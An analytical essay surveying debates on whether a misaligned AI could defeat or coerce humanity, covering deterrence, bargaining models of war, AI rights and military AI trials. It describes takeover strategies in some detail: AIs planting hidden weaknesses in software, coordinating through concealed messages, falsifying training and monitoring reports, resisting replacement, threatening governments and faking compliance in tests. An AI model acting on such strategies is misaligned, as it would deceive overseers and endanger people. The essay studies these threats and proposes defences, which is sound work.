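In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional story about an AI called Sable. In the story, hundreds of companies adopt Sable although its makers have done no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI when it starts a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this implausible now, and more so in a future with AIs as capable as Sable. He also sees the obstacles Sable overcomes as places where people could have stopped it, for example with better laboratory security or with cheap AI models that watch stronger ones for signs of malice.

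In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin makes the same complaint about the best-known forecast of an AI takeover. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a race to build superhuman AI that ends, in one version, with the death of nearly everyone. Buterin says it lets the leading AI gain "godlike" powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. In the scenario, medicine also cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and technology that advanced should have made people much harder to kill. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then.

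Buterin applies the same idea to persuasion. A person alone might be helpless against a superhuman persuader, but could have a slightly less capable AI analyst check the persuader's claims. He also expects defenders with strong AI to be able to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

He doesn't promise that people would win. He thinks they might not need to, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position in the world. This can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at W, a failed attack at F and peace at Q, and the attack succeeds with probability p. Attacking is worthwhile for it only if:

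- pW + (1 − p)F > Q, which means that p > (Q − F)/(W − F).

Suppose an AI values winning a war at 100 and failing at 0. If it values peace at 80, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 80%, but if it values peace at 5, it should attack whenever that chance is above 5%. Deterrence therefore works on an AI that is doing well under human rule but fails on one that has little to lose because it is about to be replaced by a newer model.

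The threat of a ruinous war might restrain an AI until it had the equipment to rebuild afterward. Carl Shulman argues in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that training constantly creates and destroys copies of an AI, so the AI may care little whether any particular copy survives. A failed war would then matter less to it than to a human government, provided that some copies survived with that equipment, which Shulman calls a very extreme technological demand.

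Buterin states three conditions for his defences to work. The leading AI must not control all the police forces and armies that protect people, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He regards the first condition as a political choice that could go either way. He wants governments to spread advanced AI widely to keep a balance of power, while still slowing the development of superintelligence.

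Yudkowsky replied that defences seldom arrive first in practice. He asked where people could find an AI that talks users out of delusions that other AIs have encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. One late product doesn't show that governments would neglect a threat to everyone's lives. But Buterin's argument depends on defences that people have actually installed, not ones that somebody could have invented in time.

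### How far behind the defenders could be

Kokotajlo (2025), replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, agrees that a friendly superintelligence and a company willing to use it could foil any particular method of attack, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he thinks defenders whose AI was six months behind the hostile one would lose, because the stronger AI would find a strategy they had missed or a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the lead even while AI was rapidly improving itself.

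Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought that a six-month lag might matter little, since taking over and building physical defences would both take years. The disagreement is about where the delays would come from. Defenders have time to catch up in thinking if the attacker has to build factories and robots first, but they may not if it can win with things that already exist, such as other people's drones.

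A lag of a given number of months also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found, then when the leading model manages 27 hours, a model three months behind would manage about 15 hours and one six months behind about 8.5 hours. The leader's tasks would be 3.2 times as long as those of the model six months behind. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, they would have been only 1.8 times as long. These are mostly software tasks, so the figures show how fast a lead can widen but not the odds in a war.

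Understanding AI's reviewer expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within a few months, and the public record up to mid-2025 is consistent with this. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that, within about three months of one another, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all released models that were starting to make progress on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test designed to be hard for AI.

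However, comparing released models can't show how large the lead is. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and they can use these for research, including research on successor models, before anybody outside can measure them. Two companies whose products score the same may have very different models in-house. This secrecy matters more here than in ordinary competition, because a hostile AI that escaped before release would be stronger than any model people could buy to defend themselves.

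Kokotajlo worries about trust as well as the size of the lead, because at least one of the AIs close behind the leader would have to be trustworthy. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, so the AI that people could rely on would tend to be too far behind to help. He also imagines, though *AI 2027* doesn't spell this out, that the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their rivals in 2028, leaving almost nobody independent to build defences. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that a single dominant AI would be dangerous. Buterin would spread capability to prevent it, while Kokotajlo would prefer governments to regulate AI together, partly because he thinks attack generally beats defence in this area.

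### Whose side the other AIs would take

The pessimists' main reply is that rival AIs won't help people if they side with one another. The critique *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* points out that Karnofsky assumes they would without arguing for it, so the argument has to come from elsewhere.

In a scenario Shulman describes, people lose on computer security early, without noticing. AI systems help write the programs and design the machines that later AIs run on, and they leave hidden weaknesses in all of them. By the time governments build automated armies, every AI they would turn to for help has already been subverted. The AIs could coordinate through encrypted messages, or through hints in web pages and scientific papers that human readers wouldn't understand. The war would begin when people gave an order and the machines ignored it.

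Rivalry between AIs may not help people. One participant in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* compares the AIs to the European colonial powers, which fought each other but still cut their native allies out of the deals they reached. Rivalry between countries could make things worse. Shulman thinks an escaped AI might offer its services to a country that was falling behind, in exchange for land, workers and servers.

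Different companies also use similar training methods and data, so their AIs may go wrong in similar ways. Suppose there are five strong AIs, and each has a 30% chance of siding with people. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the five always turn out alike, it is only 30%. Adding more companies therefore helps only to the extent that their AIs can turn out differently.

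The best argument that humans could hold their own is that conspiracies are hard to keep together. Shulman himself says that poorly coordinated AIs would risk destroying one another, and that a fight between two factions would leave both worse off than those that stayed out. He also thinks an AI plotting a takeover would have a harder job than any human revolutionary. Because training would penalise poor performance, it would have to do well on everything people could check, including plans for stopping a robot rebellion.

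Davidson asked why AIs should prefer deals with each other to deals with people. One faction that sided with people could expose the rest. People also have courts and contracts, and reasons to uphold them, whereas AIs that were lying and breaking the law to seize power would have little reason to trust each other's promises, which is also why revolutionaries often turn on one another.

Two other participants, Lukas Finnveden and Thane Ruthenis, were unconvinced. Ruthenis argued that people couldn't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden favours offering AIs deals, but doubts that people would credibly offer a large enough share of future resources to an AI that wanted a lot. He also thinks that once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Kraus is more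 hopeful, and thinks safety training wouldn't have to work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. This is plausible, since a single AI may be able to expose a conspiracy by reporting it, but only if people believe that AI.

### What would settle it

Experiments could help show whether AIs would report each other's plots or join them. Researchers could give AIs from different companies the chance to join a simulated plot, offer a reward for reporting it, and count how often they report each other. The tests should include AIs trained in different ways, because five models that all refuse to join for the same reason provide little more assurance than one. They should also test weaker AIs against stronger ones, since the defenders' AIs may be some months behind.

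Davidson suggests a way to check whether AIs are holding back useful defences. A company could ask its AI and, separately, human experts to list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work, because experts usually disagree about priorities, and an AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. The check would be stronger in fields such as air filtration, where people can test for themselves whether a defence works.

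The results would be most convincing for AIs not much more capable than the people testing them. A much more capable AI might recognise the test and report its fellow plotters only in simulations. Shulman hopes researchers can detect this by looking inside the models for signs of lying and by constructing situations in which a dishonest AI would wrongly believe it could get away with misbehaving. Evidence about the AIs that matter most in a war would therefore have to come from methods that still work when the AI knows people are looking for deception. It would also have to include a public measure of how far the strongest unreleased model is ahead of the best one that people have good reason to trust.

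## The view that the AI would win or settle without open war

If AIs kept a conspiracy secret, there might never be much of a war. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman described several ways people could lose well before anyone fired a shot.

Patel raised the pessimists' usual point that nobody can foresee a stronger player's moves. Shulman answered that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be hard to sketch a few ways it could come about. Someone who can't predict a grandmaster's next move still knows that strong players first build a better position and then use it to capture pieces. So Shulman looked at what human hackers, negotiators and politicians already do, and assumed only that an AI would do these things at least as well.

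### Waiting for people to build the army

In the slowest of his scenarios, the AIs that have subverted people's computers stay quiet until governments have automated their armies, which then stop obeying. The AIs would have good reasons to wait. An AI that took over the software its developers use to train and monitor it could make the reports look good, and people would go on supplying it with electricity, chips and robots. It would also be safer looking obedient than running away, because large server farms are few and easy to find, and people could still destroy them.

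People might build a robot army because governments distrust one another. Shulman thinks a country a year or two ahead could safely hold back, but countries that are about even might each fear being helpless against a rival that automated first. Even without an army, factories full of AI-run robots would amount to hard power.

Patel doubted that anyone would give a single AI control of all the robots. Shulman replied that dividing up control wouldn't help if AIs had designed all the systems to be vulnerable. As a human precedent, Patel cited Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system and explained in his Turing Award lecture how a programmer could hide a secret way into it.

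This scenario avoids the supply problem, since people do the building. But it requires people to lose control of their software without noticing, even while they build an entire industry. Shulman also says some AIs might not wait, because newer models could replace them or someone could find them out.

### Threats, bargains and human allies

An AI that moved early would have few robots or none, so Shulman expects it to favour methods that need knowledge more than equipment. It could steal money, as North Korea's government does, and hire people who didn't know who was paying them. He thinks theft would pay for small jobs but not for a national army.

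Threats would matter more, because governments would have to treat an AI with a weapon that could kill most people in the world like a nuclear power, and might not dare to destroy its servers. The AI might ask only to be left alone while it built robots and factories that could keep running without humans. Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its people to losing power for good. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true but that they could not check. He thinks such a threat would hold off countermeasures but would not by itself give the AI control of the world.

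The threat is weaker if the AI isn't yet self-sufficient, because carrying it out would eventually destroy the AI too. Governments that understood this could treat the threat as a bluff, but billions of people could die if they were wrong.

The AI could also bargain with countries that were behind in the technology. Patel couldn't imagine a government stupid enough to help an AI build robots, but Shulman thinks the AI could offer technology that the country could test at once and point out that another country would accept if this one refused. It could also threaten individual leaders. Patel recalled that Lyndon Johnson spent decades persuading southern conservatives that he was on their side, then as president did the opposite of what they expected. Shulman says there is "a lot of resistance to persuasion" and is cautious about superhuman persuasion, which he treats as one tool among several.

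He thinks an AI could need fewer allies if it made their weapons more accurate, and he cites the Gulf War as evidence. He expects surveillance to defeat any insurgency afterward.

### The conquistadors

Shulman's historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Because their weapons let them win local battles, even a small band of Spaniards was a valuable ally to the Aztecs' enemies. The Spaniards then gradually subjugated those allies too. Patel added that the British East India Company expanded similarly, by siding with one Indian kingdom against another.

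Kokotajlo makes the same comparison in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave years before *AI 2027*. He criticised what he saw as a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. He kept his overall opinion after reading more history.

Historians broadly support the point about allies. The city-state of Tlaxcala and others supplied tens of thousands of soldiers for the final siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, alongside roughly a thousand Spaniards. A year earlier the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of the city with heavy losses, so better weapons were clearly not enough. But the idea that the allies gathered around the Spaniards comes partly from the Spaniards' own letters and memoirs. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that these recast the conquest as a just war and infantilised the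 native population. The Tlaxcalans may well have thought they were using the Spaniards for their own ends.

Disease weakens the comparison more. Smallpox swept through Tenochtitlan between the Spanish retreat and the siege, killing the emperor and a large part of the population. The Spaniards hadn't planned it and didn't understand it, so the conquest is a poor measure of what skill and weapons alone can do. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests are a cleaner case, because Europeans brought no comparable epidemic to the region. He captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with small forces between 1510 and 1515, though these were ports rather than whole countries.

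The conquest of Mexico is a precedent for defeat but not for extermination. The Spaniards wanted labour and tribute, so they needed people alive. Epidemics, war and forced labour killed most of the native population over the next century, but millions of their descendants live in Mexico today. An AI that left the fighting to human factions would also need people alive, at least until it had machines of its own. After that, the comparison no longer holds. As Patel noted, much of a colony's value lies in its population, and an AI might not value people in the same way.

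In 2023 Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. That estimate includes the chance that AIs become hostile at all, so he must think a hostile AI would be more likely than that to succeed. He expects the AI to be most vulnerable in the earliest stages, when people could still find and destroy the computers it runs on.

### Why enemies usually make a deal

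In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) asks whether there would be a war at all. Most conflicts never become wars, because fighting destroys things both sides want. He relies on the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. If they can't agree, either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Any split that gives both sides more than $30, such as $31–$69, is better for both than fighting.

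More generally, let p be the AI's chance of victory, and let a and h be the costs of fighting to the AI and to humans, each as a fraction of the value of what is at stake.

- War is worth p − a to the AI, so it will accept any larger share.
- War is worth 1 − p − h to people, so they will accept any deal that leaves the AI less than p + h.
- Both sides therefore prefer any deal between p − a and p + h to war.

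The width of this range is a + h, the total cost of the war. Fearon assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over and that neither enjoys gambling. On those assumptions, two sides that agree about p always have some deal available, however much they hate each other. War can still happen if the sides disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep the deal.

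Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between people and AIs. He doesn't assume that the AIs have a government. They could pool money and vote online, or start a civil war inside an existing state, most easily a weak one.

### Why a deal could fail

Suppose the AI puts its own chance of victory at 90% and people put it at 30%. If fighting would lose each side 20% of what is at stake, as in the example above, the AI wants at least 70% and people won't let it have more than 50%, so they fight. In general, no deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates is larger than a + h.

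Goldstein expects humans and AIs to differ widely in their estimates of who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought an AI, and people don't understand well how AIs make plans. He also thinks many people would refuse to believe that AIs could be anything but obedient tools, and so would put humanity's chance of victory at 100%.

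Each side also has reasons to hide its strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence. But Fearon explains that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its odds, and that revealing its plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a way to win would face the same difficulty, since people could block any plan it revealed.

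The second problem is that AIs keep getting stronger, which makes deals hard to keep. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 units of resources to divide in each of two years, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps both years' resources. Each side loses 10 units if they fight. The AI has a 20% chance of winning in the first year and a 90% chance in the second.

- If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units.
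- If they wait, the AI can demand everything next year, because a war would then be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to them. Even if it gives them all 100 units this year, they end up with 100.

People would therefore do better to attack now, even though both sides would prefer a peace that gave people 160 units over the two years and the AI 40. (War now is worth only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the AI.) For that peace to work, the AI would have to promise to leave people 60 units next year, but by then it could take them without a fight, and nobody could force it to keep the promise.

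In this example, "attack" could mean switching the AI off. The war comes early, while people are still likely to win, which is nearly the opposite of a one-sided war. But people attack early only if they see the shift coming, and in Shulman's scenarios they don't, because the AIs hide it. Even visible shifts don't always lead to war. Fearon thinks German fear of Russia's growing army made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that this fear alone was enough to cause the war.

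Some concessions also change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Goldstein expects the same problem in bargaining over whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off-switch, because any compromise on either would make one side stronger in the next round.

Goldstein's last worry is how far a war would go once it started. Human enemies often limit wars by stopping at obvious lines, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein thinks this works because both sides have something similar to lose. AIs might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres might be inside human cities. In his numerical example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only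 one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that is more than 50% sure the other will hold back too.

Fearon is sceptical about this kind of problem between states, since two sides that both want restraint can tell each other so. AIs and people could do the same, but it would help less if the AI had a record of deceiving its makers.

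Goldstein proposes better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and perhaps a territory for AIs, such as Antarctica, so that they would have something to lose. But an AI state with its own land and industry would have much of the hard power that a hostile AI would otherwise have to build or steal.

### When one side is almost certain to win

The claim that a war would be one-sided means that the AI's chance of winning, p, is close to 1 and its cost of fighting, a, is close to 0. The most that people could keep in any deal the AI would accept is 1 − (p − a), the AI's chance of losing plus its cost of fighting. The table shows how this amount changes as the AI gets stronger, with the humans' cost of war fixed at 20. All figures are percentages of what is at stake.

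| AI's chance of victory | AI's cost of war | Least the AI would accept | Most people could keep | Least people would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

As the AI's victory becomes certain and its expected losses from fighting approach zero, the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war shrinks to a single point, at which the AI gets everything. People's fear of war doesn't widen the range, because they can't offer more than all they have. The AI would have little reason either to avoid fighting or to prefer it, and people with no hope of winning might surrender before a war began.

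A small share could still be worth having if there were much more to divide. Two percent of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would be twice the size of today's entire economy. But people would have to rely on the AI to keep paying them their share.

Goldstein doesn't dispute the one-sided argument. He restricts his own argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, and says that models like his have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". He describes human-level power as a wide middle range. If AI passes through that range as quickly as Go programs went from losing to professionals to beating them all, there may be little time to make deals.

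### Trading with people or ignoring them

A more optimistic view draws on the natural world, where species that could wipe each other out seldom do. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. People protect bees because they need pollination, mostly avoid jellyfish, and ignore plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would be more likely to trade with people, avoid them or ignore them than to destroy them, and greater ability wouldn't make destruction more likely because it would make the alternatives easier too.

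Trade also requires communication. Grace has argued that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them, and an AI could talk to people.

But people have destroyed many species they were indifferent to, by clearing the forests those species lived in. An AI that wanted land and energy could do the same to people without any hostility. And unlike jellyfish, people could switch an AI off or build a rival to it. An AI that left people alone would have to guard against them forever, whereas it would have to defeat them only once.

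In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein argue that current law pushes both sides towards conflict, and they want to change it so that trade is the better option. A company that owns an AI with goals somewhat different from its own will want to replace it with a more obedient one. The AI knows this, so it has a strong reason to resist, and governments would then back the company. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

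Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies can. They don't expect a grand peace treaty to work, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victims couldn't sue. They want many small deals instead, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery. Each deal would leave both sides better off, so going to war would mean losing the gains from all future deals.

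Some proponents of this view think trade could stay worthwhile even if AIs became better than people at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or do 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can make one design or do five repairs. The AI could make two designs in the time it takes to do one repair, so it gains by giving a person fewer than ten designs in exchange for five repairs.

This shows only that the AI gains by trading with a person who is already there. It might gain more by taking the land and electricity that support that person and using them to run another machine. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could break down if AIs were short of something people need to live, such as energy. They also accept that if an AI could reliably overpower humanity, "we are dead either way," whether or not it had rights.

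Rights could make things worse by letting a moderately powerful AI earn enough to become an overwhelmingly powerful one. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights such an AI would attack immediately, so at worst rights would delay the war. They also propose making the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people.

In the two-year example, people have an 80% chance of winning now and a 10% chance next year, so a peace that only postpones the war would take away most of their chance of surviving it. The case for rights therefore depends on whether the conditions would keep AIs from growing stronger. A court could freeze an AI's bank account, but it would have more trouble detecting that the AI had improved its reasoning.

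## How much faster thinking helps in a war

Thinking faster isn't the same as thinking better, though people who expect an AI to win open fighting usually start by pointing to its speed. The blog Wait But Why gives the example of a chimpanzee whose brain runs thousands of times faster than normal. Even with a decade to try, it couldn't work out how to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a person could do in a few hours. In the same way, a mind like a person's would still have the kind of ideas that people have, however fast it ran.

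Extra time improves decisions up to a point. When the chess odds games were slow, the engine performed about 600 rating points worse, because its human opponents played better with more time to think. A commander who has to hurry will probably make worse decisions too, so an AI could gain from speed even if its ideas were no better than a general's.

### How fast AI thinks

The usual estimate of the speed advantage compares neurons with computer chips. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a neuron can fire about 200 times a second and a chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, which makes the chip ten million times as fast.

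It makes more sense to compare how long an AI and a person take to do the same mental work than to compare chip cycles with nerve signals. The brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, while a computer needs an enormous number of operations to produce a single word. In Karnofsky's calculation, one copy of a human-level AI needs 10^14 operations a second. A computer that can do 10^15 could therefore run ten copies at human speed or, if the work could be arranged that way, one copy at ten times human speed. When hardware is limited, running each copy faster means running fewer copies.

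Today's language models write tens of words a second, or hundreds on specialised chips. People speak two or three words a second, so the models produce words very roughly ten to a hundred times as fast. The advantage is often smaller on a whole task, because a model may write pages of reasoning before it answers or wait for another program to finish, and a person usually checks the result.

### Why the gain has a limit

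Each side in a war repeatedly finds out what is happening, decides what to do and does it. Suppose thinking takes a fraction f of each cycle. If an AI does the thinking s times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the cycle runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. However large s becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the cycle spent thinking (f) | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit |
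|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When thinking takes two thirds of the cycle, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as people already gets most of the possible benefit of faster thinking. Thinking a million times as fast would add much more only if almost nothing in the cycle had to wait for the physical world.

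Physical work limits how much faster thinking can speed up an air campaign. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine document *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016), planners usually write one set of orders for each 24 hours of flying and begin detailed work on it 72 hours beforehand. If those 72 hours were all thinking, f, the share of the cycle spent thinking, would be 0.75, and infinitely fast thought would cut the cycle from four days to one. But the Air Force attributes the length of the process to physical constraints, such as the time ground crews need to prepare aircraft and pilots need to fly from distant airfields. If physical work takes half of the 72 hours, f is 0.375, and infinitely fast thought would make the cycle only 1.6 times as fast.

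A shorter cycle wouldn't necessarily mean more attacks either. The Air Force usually has at least five sets of orders in progress at once, so a new set takes effect every day however long each takes to prepare. Faster planning would mainly let each day's attacks use fresher information, which could matter a lot against an enemy who moves. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a case study on using AI to revisit the decades-old 72-hour planning timeline.

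Aircraft already in the air can attack a new target within minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides this kind of attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step can take the longest, and it is nearly all thinking: staff match a weapon to the target, check legal limits and the risk to civilians, and get approval. Suppose an attack takes 20 minutes, and the aircraft spends a third of that time flying 100 kilometres to the target at 900 kilometres an hour. If the rest is thinking, instant decisions would make the attack three times as fast. The attacker could also shorten the flight by keeping aircraft closer to likely targets, but that takes more aircraft and fuel.

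Small savings of time can matter much more when there is a deadline. Suppose a radar detects a missile 40 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre a second, and the defenders' interceptors fly equally fast. A crew that takes 20 seconds to decide will launch when the missile is 20 kilometres away, and the two will meet 10 kilometres out. If the interceptor misses, the missile lands ten seconds later, before the crew can decide again. A computer that launches immediately meets the missile 20 kilometres out, and has time for a second attempt at 10 kilometres and a third at 5. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, the crew stops the missile 70% of the time and the computer 97%. (The crew could launch three interceptors at once, but it would run out of them sooner.)

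People don't need a superintelligence to react faster in a war. Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* describes a defence system that fires on incoming rockets by itself but leaves a human to decide whether to fire on something as large as an aircraft. In the Big Think excerpt from his book, Scharre expects armies to automate wherever shooting a split second sooner makes survival much more likely, as in a dogfight. An AI's speed advantage would therefore last longest in decisions that people won't or can't leave to simpler software.

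Some military work is almost entirely thinking. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. For that analyst, f is about 0.99997, and the possible gain is about 31,000 times. But image analysis is easy to divide, so an army could also speed it up by hiring more analysts. Extra people help much less when each decision depends on how the enemy responded to the last one.

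### AI planners against officers

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas, called DASH, that compared AI planning tools written by software teams with military crews on simulated problems. The Air Force reported that in the first trial, AI made planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

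Accounts of the second trial differ. Seven teams had two weeks to write software that chose the best available weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan. He said some of the AI's plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather, which makes them harder for a person to catch.

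The Air Force's account reported better accuracy but a smaller speed advantage. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* described the software as "on par with human performance" and said it generated 30 times more options than people did. In one case 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and changing a single algorithm would have raised that to over 90%. Both accounts could be right about accuracy if the crews also made many mistakes, but neither gives the crews' error rate. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No commander could read 300 solutions to each problem, so their value depends on how well the software picks out the best ones.

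The third trial, in September 2025, gave AI tools and American, Canadian and British personnel harder problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of the plans were usable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were usable. Henley also quotes a gain in speed of "up to 90%", but cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave almost two minutes, so the figures may not all describe the same comparison.

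The comparison of 97% with 48% is between the best of several tools and the human participants overall. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team behind the trial, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, much of which the people forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written parts into a form the software could use. Drawing up options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for real operations.

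In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for three steps: identifying things of interest, matching them with the available forces and writing plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. If the software did its part almost instantly, the people's part must still have taken a fifth or a sixth of the original time. A 400-fold gain on one step can therefore shrink to a five- or sixfold gain on the whole task. Sochia's figures were his impression, though, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

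These trials scored plans on how quickly they were made and whether they would work. The published results don't show whether the side with the faster planner would have beaten an enemy who was also planning.

### Faster strikes on Iran

AI-assisted planning had its largest test in war after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence, picks out possible targets and suggests which unit should attack them. CSIS reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting team of over 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

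Palantir's chief technology officer, describing his own company's product, was quoted by the news site Rudaw as saying that planning attacks on 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. On those figures, the labour fell by a factor of 650 to 1,300, but the calendar time fell by a factor of only 13.

The number of strikes rose much less than planning speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 320 a day excluding the first day. Maven could reportedly process 5,000 a day, about 15 times as many.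 So after the first day, the campaign was probably limited by something other than the speed of choosing targets, perhaps by aircraft and munitions or by a lack of targets worth hitting.

The campaign did enormous damage, but it didn't achieve most of President Trump's aims, which were to end Iran's nuclear programme, destroy its military capabilities and change its government. By the ceasefire in April, the Pentagon said it had sunk Iran's navy and wiped out its air force. KIOS's *What has the U.S. war with Iran accomplished?* (2026) reports that Iran had nevertheless struck Israel and several Gulf countries every day, and controlled the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil. In November Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over". Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026) reports that commercial traffic through the strait was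 still about 65% below its prewar level. The strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, but the regime had survived and was demanding compensation and an American withdrawal from the region.

Analysts disagree about who came out ahead in the Iran war. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, July 2026) said that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* argues that Tehran is still losing in the long run and that America's allies have gains worth protecting. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* adds that few bombing campaigns have won a war on their own. In Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, a diplomat from a country outside the conflict says that AI seems to have helped with operations but not with strategy.

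The war with Iran is an imperfect guide to a war against a superintelligence. The United States wasn't trying to kill or enslave the population, and human officers were supposed to review every target, so a hostile AI could have attacked more widely and with fewer delays. But choosing targets quickly doesn't help much against weapons that nobody has found, and the United States couldn't stop Iran from firing back even though it was far ahead in aircraft, ships and money.

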